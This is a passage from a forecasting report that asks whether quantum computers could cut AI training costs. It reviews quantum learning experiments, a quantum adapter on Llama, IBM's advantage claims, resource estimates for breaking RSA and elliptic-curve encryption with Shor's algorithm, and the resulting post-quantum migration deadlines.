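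Several kinds of follow-up work would matter more for training cost than the theorem. A complete resource estimate for one real dataset, counting every gate, sample and measurement, would show whether the 10⁸ passes are realistic. If the true number were closer to a hundred, oracle sketching could become useful for large scientific datasets, but it would still not make language models cheaper. Tests against classical methods tuned to the same data would show how much of the memory saving remains. Running the method on hardware would also matter, because existing demonstrations of quantum memory advantages, such as a recent 12-qubit experiment, use much simpler tasks.

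The most important result would reduce the memory needed to train a neural network without slowing the training down much. Dean's forecast treats high-bandwidth memory as a bottleneck, so such a saving could let companies train larger models with the same supply of chips. It isn't possible to read 685 billion weights out of 60 qubits, so the quantum computer would have to produce a much smaller model that performs as well as the large one. Zhao and colleagues have shown that this is possible for linear classifiers with sparse inputs, but nobody has shown it for a language model.

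## Experiments on existing quantum processors: what they show about AI training

Zhao and colleagues tested oracle sketching only on ordinary computers. Other researchers have combined machine learning with real quantum processors. Whether their results should get more weight in a forecast than a proof depends on what the processor did and what computing resources an ordinary computer would have needed for the same work. Forecasters may be inclined to give them more weight because a working machine seems closer to a product than a proof does.

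### Learning about unknown quantum states

*Quantum advantage in learning from experiments* (Huang, Broughton and colleagues, 2021) used up to 40 qubits of Google's Sycamore processor to show that a quantum computer can learn some physical facts from far fewer experiments than would be needed without one. The team studied unknown quantum states, which are hard to learn about because measuring a state destroys it. For each copy of the state, a researcher has to choose one of three basic ways to measure a qubit, called X, Y and Z.

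In one test, the team prepared many copies of a state with a hidden pattern, such as X for the first qubit, Z for the second and so on. Measuring the qubits according to the pattern gives 1 or −1 for each, and the product of these numbers has the same sign 97.5 per cent of the time. With any other pattern, the product is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The learner received two candidate patterns only after all the measurements, and had to pick the right one.

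A conventional learner measures one copy at a time and has to guess how to measure each qubit. If the pattern involves 20 qubits, a random guess matches the whole pattern about once in 3.5 billion (3²⁰) tries. Huang and colleagues prove that even the best conventional strategy needs on the order of 2ⁿ copies for n qubits. A quantum learner can store two copies and measure them jointly, which shows whether the two products agree for every possible pattern at once. They agree about 95 per cent of the time for the right pattern and half the time for a wrong one. On a perfect machine, about ten pairs would be enough for any number of qubits.

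Sycamore misreads a qubit 3 to 7 per cent of the time. Even so, the joint measurements reached 70 per cent accuracy with far fewer copies than the proven minimum for any conventional strategy. For systems of ten or more qubits, the conventional method that the team ran could not reach that accuracy with 5,000 copies.

Another test concerned unknown physical processes, half of which would look the same if time ran backwards. A standard machine-learning method separated the two kinds cleanly, without labelled examples, using data from 500 quantum-enhanced runs per process, but found no difference using data from 1,000 conventional runs per process.

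The experiment involved machine learning, but the quantum processor didn't train anything. It collected the data, and an ordinary neural network, trained on simulations of fewer than eight qubits, interpreted the results of the first test. The saving is in the number of experiments. As in the cases Cotler and colleagues described, it exists only because the data, unlike text, start out as quantum states. Even for quantum data, the team had to create the unknown states inside the processor, because suitable sensors don't exist yet.

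On an online forum, one reader thought the result might offer a way to train much larger AI systems faster. The reader said quantum computers would probably do this kind of work on real problems within two decades, which would be especially worrying for anyone who fears a very sudden takeoff in AI capabilities. A commenter replied that quantum speedups exist for only a few problems, each because of its particular structure, and asked which machine-learning algorithm the reader had in mind. Others said the experiment was about modelling quantum systems and had nothing to do with AI as we know it. One commenter agreed that quantum computing could lead to a sudden takeoff, and predicted one by 2040 if AI companies routinely used quantum computers by 2030.

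The sceptics were right about this result. Readers can easily mistake "exponentially fewer experiments" for "exponentially less computing", but only a reduction in computing would make training cheaper.

### Twelve qubits against 62 bits

*Demonstrating an unconditional separation between quantum and classical information resources* (Kretschmer, Grewal and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of a memory advantage on H1-1, Quantinuum's 20-qubit trapped-ion computer. The memory bound behind the test is a theorem, like that of Zhao and colleagues, so no future algorithm can overturn it.

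The task has two stages. The machine first receives a description of a random 12-qubit state and prepares that state. It then receives random instructions for measuring the state and outputs the resulting 12 bits. A classical machine could attempt the task by storing information about the state in the first stage, before the measurement instructions arrive, and using it to produce a likely output in the second. The theorem sets a lower limit on how much information the classical machine must store.

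The score for n qubits is the average of

2ⁿ × p(z) − 1

where p(z) is the probability that a perfect quantum computer would output the string z. With 12 qubits there are 4,096 possible strings. Blind guesses have an average probability of 1/4,096 and score 0. A perfect quantum computer produces likely strings more often, so the average probability is about 2/4,096 and the score is about 1.

H1-1 scored 0.427 over 10,000 trials. A classical machine needs at least 78 bits of memory to match that score, or 62 after a generous allowance for statistical error. Kretschmer and colleagues describe a classical method that needs at most 382 bits, so H1-1's true memory saving is between 5-fold and 32-fold.

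Craig Gidney, a quantum-computing researcher, objected that this count leaves out the machine's control system. Storing the position of each of the 12 ions as a 32-bit number takes 384 bits. He compared the machine to a computer that costs $100 million but needs only $12 worth of memory, on sale next to an old ENIAC for $640. Aaronson, who helped design the experiment, replies in his blog post *Quantum Information Supremacy* that the control system could in principle hold a description of the state, but that it's wildly implausible that this explains the results. That is a good answer if the question is whether the predictions of quantum mechanics hold, but a forecaster estimating what a computation costs should side with Gidney, because nobody can buy the qubits without the control system.

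A larger experiment would make the control system matter less. To match a 26-qubit experiment with a nearly perfect score, a classical machine would need at least 1.1 million bits, or about 140 kilobytes. But Aaronson explains why this kind of advantage is hard to scale. To prove that a task needs K classical bits, an experiment must use at least 2ᴷ different states, and producing that many takes circuits of about K gates. Replacing the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100, or 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits, would therefore take at least several hundred billion gates. At 10⁵ logical gates a second, preparing the state once would take about 74 days, and the first measurement would destroy it.

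The experiment also does not establish a minimum classical computing time. Anyone who had the whole circuit from the start could easily calculate the output of 12 qubits, because their state has only 4,096 amplitudes. Nothing in the task resembles training, and the result gives no reason to expect cheaper AI. It does make it harder to argue that large quantum states are physically impossible, which should slightly raise the probability that useful quantum computers will exist.

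### A language model with a quantum adapter

The company Multiverse Computing has come closer to practical AI by running a small part of a widely used language model on an IBM quantum processor. *Quantum-enhanced Large Language Models on Quantum Hardware via Cayley Unitary Adapters* (Aizpurua, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes adding an adapter to Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. An adapter is a small set of new weights that developers train while leaving the model's original weights unchanged.

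The adapter sits at a point where Llama represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers. It splits the list into 1,024 groups of four and rotates each group, which changes the numbers but not the length of the vector they form. A rotation of four numbers has six adjustable parameters, so the adapter has 6,144.

Two qubits have four amplitudes, so the quantum processor can load a group of four numbers, apply the rotation as a quantum gate and measure the result. It repeats this 8,192 times to estimate the size of each output number. The measurements don't show whether a number is positive or negative, so an ordinary computer stores the signs of the inputs and attaches them to the outputs. Without some correction for the signs, the adapter made a smaller test model worse.

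With the adapter, Llama's perplexity on a standard test fell 1.4 per cent, from 8.877 to 8.752. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The training text was 22 per cent English Wikipedia and the test text also comes from Wikipedia, so part of the gain may come from training on text in a similar style. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, the scores with and without the adapter differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

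Aizpurua and colleagues trained the adapter entirely on ordinary computers. They also calculated the improvement in perplexity there, because running the whole test on the quantum processor would have cost too much. A simulation that included the processor's noise gave a perplexity of 8.759, nearly as good as the result without noise.

The processor ran the finished adapter on a few examples, including two exam questions that the original Llama tended to get wrong. One full run took about 4 hours 24 minutes for what works out to 83 tokens. If IBM billed every second at the $1.60 it charged for its older Falcon processor, that run would cost about $25,000. For each token, the quantum processor took the place of 1,024 multiplications by a 4 × 4 matrix, which a laptop can do in microseconds.

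When the researchers replaced the small rotations with a purely classical adapter, one unrestricted table of numbers, perplexity fell to 8.585, more than twice the improvement the rotations gave. But that table has 16.8 million parameters, about 2,730 times as many as the quantum version, whose small size the researchers present as its main attraction. They did not report how an ordinary adapter of similar size, about 6,000 parameters, performs on Llama.

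Their tests on SmolLM2, a much smaller model that they had first compressed, allow a fairer comparison. An ordinary adapter with 8.09 million parameters lowered perplexity from 35.31 to 31.37, while one in a form that a quantum processor could run, with 8.66 million, lowered it only to 32.14. The ordinary adapter also did better at every other size where their parameter counts were similar. The preprint's claim that the quantum-compatible kind does about as well with half the parameters is based on comparing adapters with equal block sizes and accepting a somewhat worse perplexity.

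Larger quantum blocks would make the adapter more powerful, but current hardware can't run them. With three qubits per block, simulated noise raised SmolLM2's perplexity to 1,189. Even for two-qubit blocks, the preprint gives inconsistent perplexities, 34.92 in the text and 45.50 in a table that assumes 1,024 measurements per block. The higher figure is worse than the model's perplexity without the adapter.

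Aizpurua and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary computer can simulate their circuits, and they claim no computational advantage. They hope that quantum circuits will eventually describe large rotations compactly. For example, a 10-qubit circuit with about 2,000 adjustable parameters acts on 1,024 numbers, while a general rotation of that size has about 524,000 parameters. But the circuit can produce only a small fraction of those rotations, and the promising results for large blocks came from general rotations. An ordinary computer can also easily store 2,000 parameters and simulate 10 qubits. A real advantage would need circuits too large to simulate, and evidence that language models benefit from them.

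Some press coverage got this badly wrong. The Ukrainian site 24tv.ua ran the headline *Новую модель ИИ обучили с помощью квантового компьютера* ("New AI model trained with a quantum computer"), although the article quotes Aizpurua saying that his team trains the adapter classically. Someone who read only the headline might well have shortened their AI timeline.

### IBM's claims of quantum advantage

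In these experiments, researchers used quantum processors to do work that ordinary computers could also do, or to learn about quantum states that had been deliberately prepared on them. In July 2026, IBM made claims about computations that it says classical computers can't practically match. *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* presents three of them, each with a method for checking the answer when no classical computer can.

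One experiment, with the University of Chicago, is a sampling task, in which the processor runs a complicated circuit and outputs random strings with the probabilities set by that circuit. Classical computers can efficiently simulate circuits made only of Clifford gates, but adding T gates quickly makes simulation harder. The researchers checked the machine on Clifford-only circuits, then added T gates while keeping the same built-in error checks. IBM (2026) reports that the computation used 70 logical qubits, 2,415 two-qubit operations and 468 T gates, and took about 15 minutes.

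These logical qubits are much less reliable than the ones quantum training algorithms would need. Their error rates were about ten times lower than those of the physical qubits, partly because the researchers threw away runs in which they detected an error. If a physical operation fails once in a thousand times, a logical one would fail about once in ten thousand. The target in the earlier example, with 4,000 physical qubits per logical qubit, was one failure in 10¹⁸. Throwing away bad runs also stops working for long computations, because almost every run contains an error.

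The other two experiments simulate physics. IBM's (2026) announcement with the software company Qedma describes a model of a magnet under rhythmic pulses, run on up to 74 qubits. The quantum results showed long-lasting oscillations, while several classical methods, some run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, gave results that conflicted with one another. IBM's (2026) announcement with Algorithmiq describes a simulation of how information spreads through an irregular material. The results stayed stable when the researchers deliberately changed the noise in the machine.

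*IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* (Greene, 2026) reports that IBM has dared others to refute these claims. The circuits are on a public website, the Quantum Advantage Tracker, where anyone can submit a better classical calculation. Algorithmiq's problem had been there for eight months before the announcement, and IBM says no classical method had worked reliably on all of it. The Chicago circuits were posted only with the announcement, so that claim had received the least scrutiny. The companies are also describing their own products. And a disagreement between classical methods is weaker evidence than a proof that all of them must fail.

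Researchers soon found ways to reproduce on classical computers the sampling experiment with which Google claimed a quantum advantage in 2019, as Starr (2026) recalls in *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds What Could Take a Supercomputer*. She describes a newer sampling experiment by researchers including Tigran Sedrakyan of the company BlueQubit. They used 61 qubits of Nighthawk r2, a processor that IBM's customers can use over the internet, and produced a million samples in 19 seconds. They estimate that the supercomputer Frontier would take 110 years, but accept that a better classical algorithm could greatly reduce that time.

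If nobody ever finds a faster classical algorithm, the estimate of 1.2 × 10²⁷ classical operations stands. That many operations would occupy a million H100s for about a week at full speed and cost several hundred million dollars at the rental prices used earlier. On this task, the quantum processor is about 180 million times faster than Frontier. Using that speedup to forecast training cost would be a serious mistake, because it measures how hard the processor is for a classical computer to simulate, and the processor can't apply those 10²⁷ operations to anything else. A system can be hard to simulate and still be unable to train a language model. Simulating every molecule in a cup of tea, for example, would take even more operations.

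Each sample came from a circuit with 918 two-qubit gates. A company multiplying matrices on the same processor would have to build the multiplication from such gates, and would face the slowdown that Gundlach and colleagues calculated. The sampling task also avoids the loading and readout problems, since it needs no dataset and any random string with the right statistics counts as an answer. The two physics simulations are closer to being useful, because scientists might want their results.

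### Quantum computers as a source of training data

Those simulations suggest that producing training data is a more promising way for quantum computers to help AI than training models. A quantum computer could produce data that classical computers can't calculate, and an ordinary neural network could learn from it. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning*, a July 2026 review by researchers at Google, cites proofs that adding data from quantum computers to a classical training set can make classical models more powerful than classical computation alone.

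A simple example shows how this is possible. Suppose a material's energy in a magnetic field of strength x is a + bx, and only a quantum computer can work out a and b. It finds an energy of −5 when x is 0 and −4.4 when x is 1. An ordinary computer can then predict −4.7 for a field of 0.5, even though it could not have calculated the first two energies itself. Real materials have many more unknowns, and the method works only when the answers follow a pattern that a model can learn from a reasonable number of examples. Huang and colleagues note that, for some properties of quantum materials, classical models are rigorously guaranteed to be able to learn the pattern from measurement data.

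This avoids most of the obstacles that quantum training algorithms face. The input is a short description of a molecule or material, and the output can be a single number, such as its energy. The quantum computer is needed only to produce the data, so the finished model runs on GPUs at the usual speed and price.

Quantum computing could matter most in chemistry and materials science, for example in the search for better catalysts, battery electrolytes and superconductors. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* lists quantum simulation among the few uses for which researchers have developed a concrete application nearly to deployment, along with codebreaking and one specialised optimisation problem.

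The data also have to be accurate. If a quantum computer labels thousands of molecules with energies that nobody can check, a model trained on them will learn the machine's errors along with the physics. The checking methods in IBM's experiments may therefore be more useful for AI than the advantage claims. Laboratory measurements and approximate classical simulations can supply similar data, often for less money, so the quantum data have to be enough better to justify the higher price.

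The amount of data would be tiny for a general-purpose language model. If a quantum computer took 15 minutes per molecule, the length of IBM's sampling run, it would produce about 35,000 examples a year. At 100 tokens each, that is 3.5 million tokens, compared with about 10¹³ in a large training set. But 35,000 unusually accurate examples could noticeably improve a specialised model that predicts how catalysts behave.

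Training AI models on data from quantum processors could change a forecast of when AI will design new materials, but only if someone shows that a model trained partly on quantum data beats one whose developers spent the same money on classical simulations and laboratory work. It should have almost no effect on a forecast of the automated coder, whose skills don't depend on knowing the energies of molecules. Better materials might eventually lead to better chips, but companies would first have to discover, test and manufacture them, which usually takes many years.

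AI may well do more for quantum computing in the next few years than quantum computing does for AI. The same review describes neural networks that detect and correct errors in quantum computers, and AI systems that search for more efficient error-correcting codes. It speculates that this work could make reliable quantum computers arrive sooner. If so, the arrival date of a useful quantum computer depends partly on the AI timeline. A forecaster who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 or 2028 has some reason to expect large quantum computers sooner as well, but those computers would arrive too late to help create the AI researchers.

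## Breaking encryption: estimates for unbuilt machines that moved deadlines

In 2026 the US government, Google and the internet company Cloudflare brought forward their dates for replacing widely used encryption. At least two of them did so partly because of calculations about quantum computers that nobody has built. These calculations, called resource estimates, are estimates of the qubits, operations and running time that a specific algorithm needs on a specific kind of machine. Since 2019, researchers have cut the estimated size of a machine that could break RSA-2048, a common form of encryption, from 20 million physical qubits to under a million. Their results depend on hardware as much as the proofs about machine learning do, but people had much better reasons to act on them.

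### What Shor's algorithm does

An RSA public key contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. In RSA-2048, N is 2,048 bits long, or 617 decimal digits. Anyone who finds the primes can work out the private key. In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that finds the primes by looking for a repeating pattern.

Take N = 21. Dividing the powers of 2 by 21 leaves the remainders 2, 4, 8, 16, 11 and 1, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 6. Raising 2 to half the period gives 8. The numbers on either side of 8 are 7 and 9, which share the factors 7 and 3 with 21, and those are the two primes. With a 2,048-bit N, the sequence can run for something like 10⁶⁰⁰ terms before it repeats, so a classical computer can't just write it out. A quantum computer finds the period in four steps:

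1. Put one register into a superposition of a huge range of exponents e.
2. Calculate the remainder of gᵉ divided by N in a second register, where g is a fixed number (2 in the example).
3. Measure the second register. Only the exponents that give the measured remainder survive in the first. If the remainder is 4, these are 2, 8, 14, 20 and so on, spaced one period apart.
4. Apply a quantum Fourier transform, which makes amplitudes cancel except at values that reveal the spacing. A measurement and a short classical calculation then give the period.

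Shor's algorithm avoids the loading and readout problems of quantum machine learning. The input is 256 bytes long, and the computer calculates the remainders instead of looking them up, so it needs no QRAM. The answer is a single number, and anyone can check it by multiplying the two primes together, so the user can spot a failed run immediately and try again.

Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects Bitcoin and much of the web, relies on a different problem, which a variant of the algorithm also solves. Its keys are usually only 256 bits long, so a quantum computer needs less arithmetic to break them.

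### From 20 million qubits to under a million

In 2012 Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, reduced the estimate to 20 million. They assumed superconducting qubits in a flat grid, each connected only to its neighbours, with one gate in a thousand failing. The machine would check for errors every microsecond, and its control system would take 10 microseconds to read a measurement and react.

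They achieved this reduction by combining techniques from nine earlier papers. The attack takes about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates, according to their formulas. A Toffoli gate flips one qubit if two others are both 1, and quantum arithmetic relies heavily on it.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) keeps all of these hardware assumptions and lowers the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of under a week. Because the assumptions are the same, the whole reduction comes from better theory.

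Much of it comes from a way of calculating with large numbers without ever storing one. Researchers had widely assumed that arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers needs at least 2,048 logical qubits. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher showed how to use fewer by working with remainders. The number 17, for example, leaves remainders of 2, 2 and 3 when divided by 3, 5 and 7, and no other number below 105 does. A computer can multiply large numbers by multiplying their small remainders separately. For RSA-2048, Gidney gives a set of 25,000 suitable primes, each 22 bits long. The computer works through the primes one at a time, adding each one's contribution to a running total and keeping only the total's leading bits. The total is slightly wrong, but Gidney shows that the algorithm can still find the period.

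The 2024 version needed about 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney's version needs less than a hundredth as many, and only 1,399 logical qubits. He also packs idle logical qubits more densely and uses fewer resources to prepare the special states that Toffoli gates consume. One step relies on an unproven conjecture that suitable sets of primes are easy to find, but he tested this on an ordinary computer, which found the set for RSA-2048 in ten seconds.

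The new attack uses far fewer qubits, but for much longer. The 2019 version takes 20 million qubits for 8 hours, or 160 million qubit-hours, while a million qubits running for a full week comes to 168 million. Someone renting the machine by the qubit-hour might save very little. But a smaller machine can be built years earlier, which matters more than the price when forecasting code-breaking.

### The 2026 estimates

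For the elliptic curve that Bitcoin uses, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Google, March 2026) estimates that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could recover a private key in minutes. The Google researchers again assume a flat grid of fast superconducting qubits and one error in a thousand. Their circuit uses fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates. At one gate every 10 microseconds, the reaction time Gidney assumes, 90 million gates take 15 minutes.

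Outsiders can't see what produced this reduction, because Google withheld the circuit to avoid helping attackers. Instead, it published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others verify, without seeing the circuit, that it works and has the stated size. Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security company Trail of Bits, found a software bug in an earlier version that would have let someone prove a false claim. Even a sound proof covers only the circuit, so readers still have to judge the hardware assumptions themselves.

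*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026), from the California company Oratomic, describes a very different machine. Its qubits are single atoms that lasers can move around, so any two can interact. The machine can therefore use high-rate codes, which protect many logical qubits in one block but need connections between distant qubits. If the attack takes about as many logical qubits as Google's circuit, 10,000 atoms would mean fewer than ten physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with about 700 in Gidney's design. Oratomic's researchers also attribute the low qubit count to more efficient logical operations and circuits.

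This design is slow, taking an estimated few days to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key with 26,000 atoms. Three days for a circuit of 90 million Toffoli gates allows about 3 milliseconds per gate, 300 times as long as on the superconducting machine. Breaking an RSA-2048 key would take 10 to 100 times longer than the elliptic-curve key, or between a month and most of a year. Codes this compact also need gate error rates of around one in a thousand while the machine moves thousands of atoms.

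### Which deadlines moved

Many of the dates are older than these estimates. The US National Security Agency set its requirements for quantum-resistant encryption three years before Gidney's paper (NSA, 2022). According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), the US target of 2035 for the whole federal government comes from an earlier national security memorandum. The UK chose its dates in March 2025, two months before Gidney's paper. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Sets 2035 Deadline for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* lists them as 2028 for a plan, 2031 for the most important systems and 2035 for everything.

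Google is the clearest case of estimates moving a deadline. In March 2026, it set a 2029 deadline for its own migration to quantum-safe encryption, citing progress in hardware, error correction and estimates of the resources needed for factoring. In April, Cloudflare also chose 2029, citing the new results from Google and Oratomic. Microsoft has the same date, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era*. France's security agency will stop approving products without quantum-safe encryption from 2027.

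The US government gave less specific reasons for moving its deadlines. An executive order of 22 June 2026 requires federal agencies to protect their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030 for key exchange and the end of 2031 for digital signatures, while other federal systems keep the 2035 target. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration* quotes the White House's aim of safeguarding sensitive data, infrastructure and the digital economy. The Google and Oratomic estimates came out three months before the order and may well have influenced it, but the timing alone is weak evidence.

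The UK kept its deadlines. In December 2026 its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was still asking organisations to finish their highest-priority work by the start of 2031. The British and American governments had access to the same published estimates but responded differently, although the new American deadlines for sensitive systems are now close to the British ones.

### Weaknesses that AI models found

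Other changes in late 2026 had a different cause. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on a proposed quantum-resistant signature scheme called HAWK and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used data cipher. Neither attack affected a system in use.

On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the standards now replacing RSA. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the results. One paper describes a new quantum attack on the two standards, while the other three support the security of lattice-based encryption. The attack would need a quantum computer with more qubits than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to NPR's *Anthropic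 has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026).

Two days later the NSA urged operators of national security systems to migrate faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes a joint statement by US agencies that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Oreskovic (2026), in *Amazon, Apple, OpenAI, Anthropic and other top AI and tech companies*, reports that these and other companies called for stronger encryption "as soon as possible". Cloudflare (2026) then moved its deadline again, from 2029 to 2027, this time citing AI-accelerated research.

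Adopting the new encryption sooner can make sense even after a weakness is found in it. Daniele Micciancio, a cryptographer quoted in The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear*, explains that organisations that stopped migrating would be left with RSA, which takes far fewer quantum resources to break. Other cryptographers recommend combining several schemes and making them easy to replace, which also protects against undiscovered weaknesses.

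Cloudflare's two changes came less than eight months apart. The move to 2029 is evidence about quantum computers because it followed new estimates of how large the machine would need to be. The move to 2027 mostly reflects concern about what AI can do to mathematics, so it shouldn't change the expected date for a large quantum computer.

### How close the hardware is

Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel's 2020 paper *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing* extrapolated the qubit numbers and error rates of superconducting machines. Optimistically assuming that exponential progress would continue, they estimated a less than 5 per cent chance of a proof of concept for fault-tolerant computing before 2026, and a less than 5 per cent chance of a machine that could break RSA-2048 before 2039.

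How accurate the first forecast was depends on what counts as a proof of concept. At the start of 2026, no superconducting processor had the roughly 4,000 physical qubits needed for one almost perfect logical qubit. But in December 2024 Google had already reported a more basic success with Willow, a 105-qubit chip whose error correction removed more errors than the extra qubits introduced. Each time the team enlarged the surface code by one step, the logical error rate fell by a factor of 2.14, and the largest logical qubit lasted more than twice as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

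The 2039 date looks less safe now because the estimated size of the required machine has shrunk. Gidney's paper alone cut it by a factor of about twenty. If we crudely assume that the number of good qubits doubles every two years, the smaller machine would arrive almost nine years earlier, in about 2030. Better theory can therefore justify a large change in an expected date when the only thing missing is a big enough machine.

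But the qubits also have to improve. Running 1,399 logical qubits for a week involves nearly 10¹⁵ rounds of error checking, so each logical qubit can fail only about once in 10¹⁵ rounds. Willow's logical qubit failed about once in 700 rounds. If each step cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14, reaching the target would take 37 more steps and about 13,000 physical qubits for each logical one. The whole machine would then need about 18 million physical qubits, close to the 2019 figure, although Gidney's denser storage would reduce this. In a related test on simpler codes, Google's team also found bursts of errors about once an hour and did not yet understand the cause. A week-long computation would have to survive at least 168 of these bursts.

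Other machines meet some of the requirements. Quantinuum's Helios, a trapped-ion computer announced in November 2025, has gates that fail less than once in a thousand operations, but it has only 98 qubits. Two months earlier, a team at Caltech had trapped 6,100 atoms in an array but had not yet computed with them. The logical qubits in IBM's sampling experiment made errors far too often for Shor's algorithm. IBM plans a machine for 2033 or later with 2,000 logical qubits that can run a billion gates. On paper, that machine could run Google's elliptic-curve circuit, but it could not run enough gates to break RSA-2048.

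Aaronson, who spent years correcting hype about quantum computers, became more optimistic in late 2025. He called it a live possibility that a fault-tolerant quantum computer would run Shor's algorithm before the 2028 US presidential election. Factoring a very small number would count, so he was not predicting that RSA-2048 would be broken by then. In December he warned that people who estimate the computing resources needed to break real encryption would at some point stop publishing the details, and three months later Google withheld its circuit.

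Some physicists and mathematicians doubt that large quantum computers will ever work. Mikhail Dyakonov argued in *The Case Against Quantum Computing* (2018) that a useful machine would have to control more continuous quantities than there are particles in the universe. The usual reply is that error correction only has to fix faults in the physical qubits, not control each of those quantities. The mathematician Gil Kalai expects noise to affect many qubits together, in patterns that error correction can't handle. Willow is evidence against this at a scale of about a hundred qubits, though its hourly bursts of errors are the sort of thing that would worry him. The physicist Gerard 't Hooft suspects that a classical theory underlies quantum mechanics and limits what quantum computers can do. Only much larger machines could test this.

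These doubts limit how confident any forecast should be. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that one of the sceptics is right should put the probability that a large quantum computer will be built at no more than 90 per cent, however late the date.

### Why these estimates carried weight

An RSA-2048 key will still have 2,048 bits in 2035, so every theoretical improvement brings the machine needed to break it closer to what can be built. A quantum method for training AI, by contrast, has to compete with GPUs that keep getting cheaper, on training runs that keep growing.

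Classical computers also offer little competition in breaking RSA-2048. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer used Claude to help factor an 896-bit RSA number on ordinary hardware. The Straits Times' *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge* reports that this took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips. By the usual formula for the best known classical method, a 2,048-bit number is about 35 billion times harder and would take roughly a billion years on the same chips. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers RSA-2048 out of classical reach. Nobody has proved that a fast classical method is impossible, but decades of searching have not found one, and rumours in November that an AI had done so were false.

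For the same reason, a code-breaking machine can be very slow and expensive and still be useful. At the price per qubit of IBM's Falcon processor, using a million qubits for a week would cost about $36 billion. A company that wants cheaper training would not pay that, especially for a machine so much slower than a GPU at arithmetic. A government might pay it for an important enough key, because it has no cheaper way to get the answer.

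The estimates also include nearly everything the machine would need. Gidney counts the qubits for error correction, for moving data around the chip and for preparing the special states, and he states how fast and accurate the hardware has to be, so readers can see which assumption to watch. For example, if gates fail three times in a thousand instead of once, each surface-code logical qubit takes between three and four times as many physical qubits. No comparable count exists for training a useful language model on a quantum computer.

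Results about unbuilt machines are still hard to verify because, as Ryan points out in The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards*, "You can't just use a machine and check it." His own discovery of the bug in Google's certificate shows how errors can get through. Resource estimates are easier to check, since a classical computer can test much of the arithmetic on ordinary bits, as Gidney did.

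### Moving a deadline without moving the forecast

A deadline for replacing encryption has to come well before a quantum computer can break it. Attackers can copy encrypted data now and read it once they have one, so the danger begins when the data is sent. Replacing encryption is also slow. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that past changes of this kind took 10 to 20 years.

Under a rule proposed by Michele Mosca, a quantum-computing researcher, an organisation has a problem if the time its data must stay secret plus the time it needs to migrate is longer than the time until a quantum computer can break its encryption. Suppose a hospital has to keep records secret for 15 years and needs 8 years to replace its encryption. If it starts in 2027, it will still be sending some records under the old encryption in 2034, and those must stay secret until 2049. The hospital should start now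 whether it expects the machine in 2035 or 2045, because both dates fall before 2049.

The size of the possible loss matters too. Suppose a bank thinks a code-breaking machine has an even chance of appearing by 2040 and a 1 per cent chance of appearing between 2030 and 2035. Finishing its migration in 2030 instead of 2035 would cost an extra $20 million, and an attack on the old encryption would cost $1 billion. The expected loss from waiting is $10 million, so the bank waits. If a new estimate raises the 1 per cent chance to 5 per cent, the expected loss rises to $50 million and the bank should migrate early, even if its even-chance date is still 2040.

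In this example, a small change in belief moves the bank's deadline by five years. Published forecasts of when the machine will be built still vary widely. Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* gives the mainstream range as five to twenty years. The National Law Review's *Quantum Readiness Is a Boardroom Issue* concludes that because the date is so uncertain, the practical question for an organisation is how long its own migration would take.

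The US government meant to finish replacing its encryption by 2035. Infosecurity Magazine's article on vendors treats that deadline as a forecast, describing the arrival of the code-breaking machine as having moved from 2035 to possibly 2030. An AI forecaster would make the same mistake by taking the new deadlines as evidence that quantum computers are coming five years sooner. The estimates by Gidney, Google and Oratomic are better evidence of when quantum computers will arrive, because they give the size of the machine and the assumptions behind it.

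## Thermodynamic and analog chips: energy savings estimated from simulations and small prototypes

Large quantum computers may never work well enough to be useful. That risk is much lower for the chips in this section, because factories can make them from transistors. Extropic, an American start-up, has designed a chip that computes with random bits. A separate team has designed analog memory that does part of a language model's computation. Estimates suggest that each design could use up to about 10,000 times less energy than a GPU, but they come mostly from simulations and concern inference, which means running a trained model.

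### How random bits produce an image

Extropic's *TSU 101* (2025) describes a chip that takes the parameters of a probability distribution and outputs samples from it. The distribution comes from an energy-based model, which gives every possible output x a score E(x), called its energy, and produces x with probability proportional to e^(−E(x)). This energy is unrelated to the electricity the chip uses. In an image model, training gives realistic images low scores, so the model produces them often.

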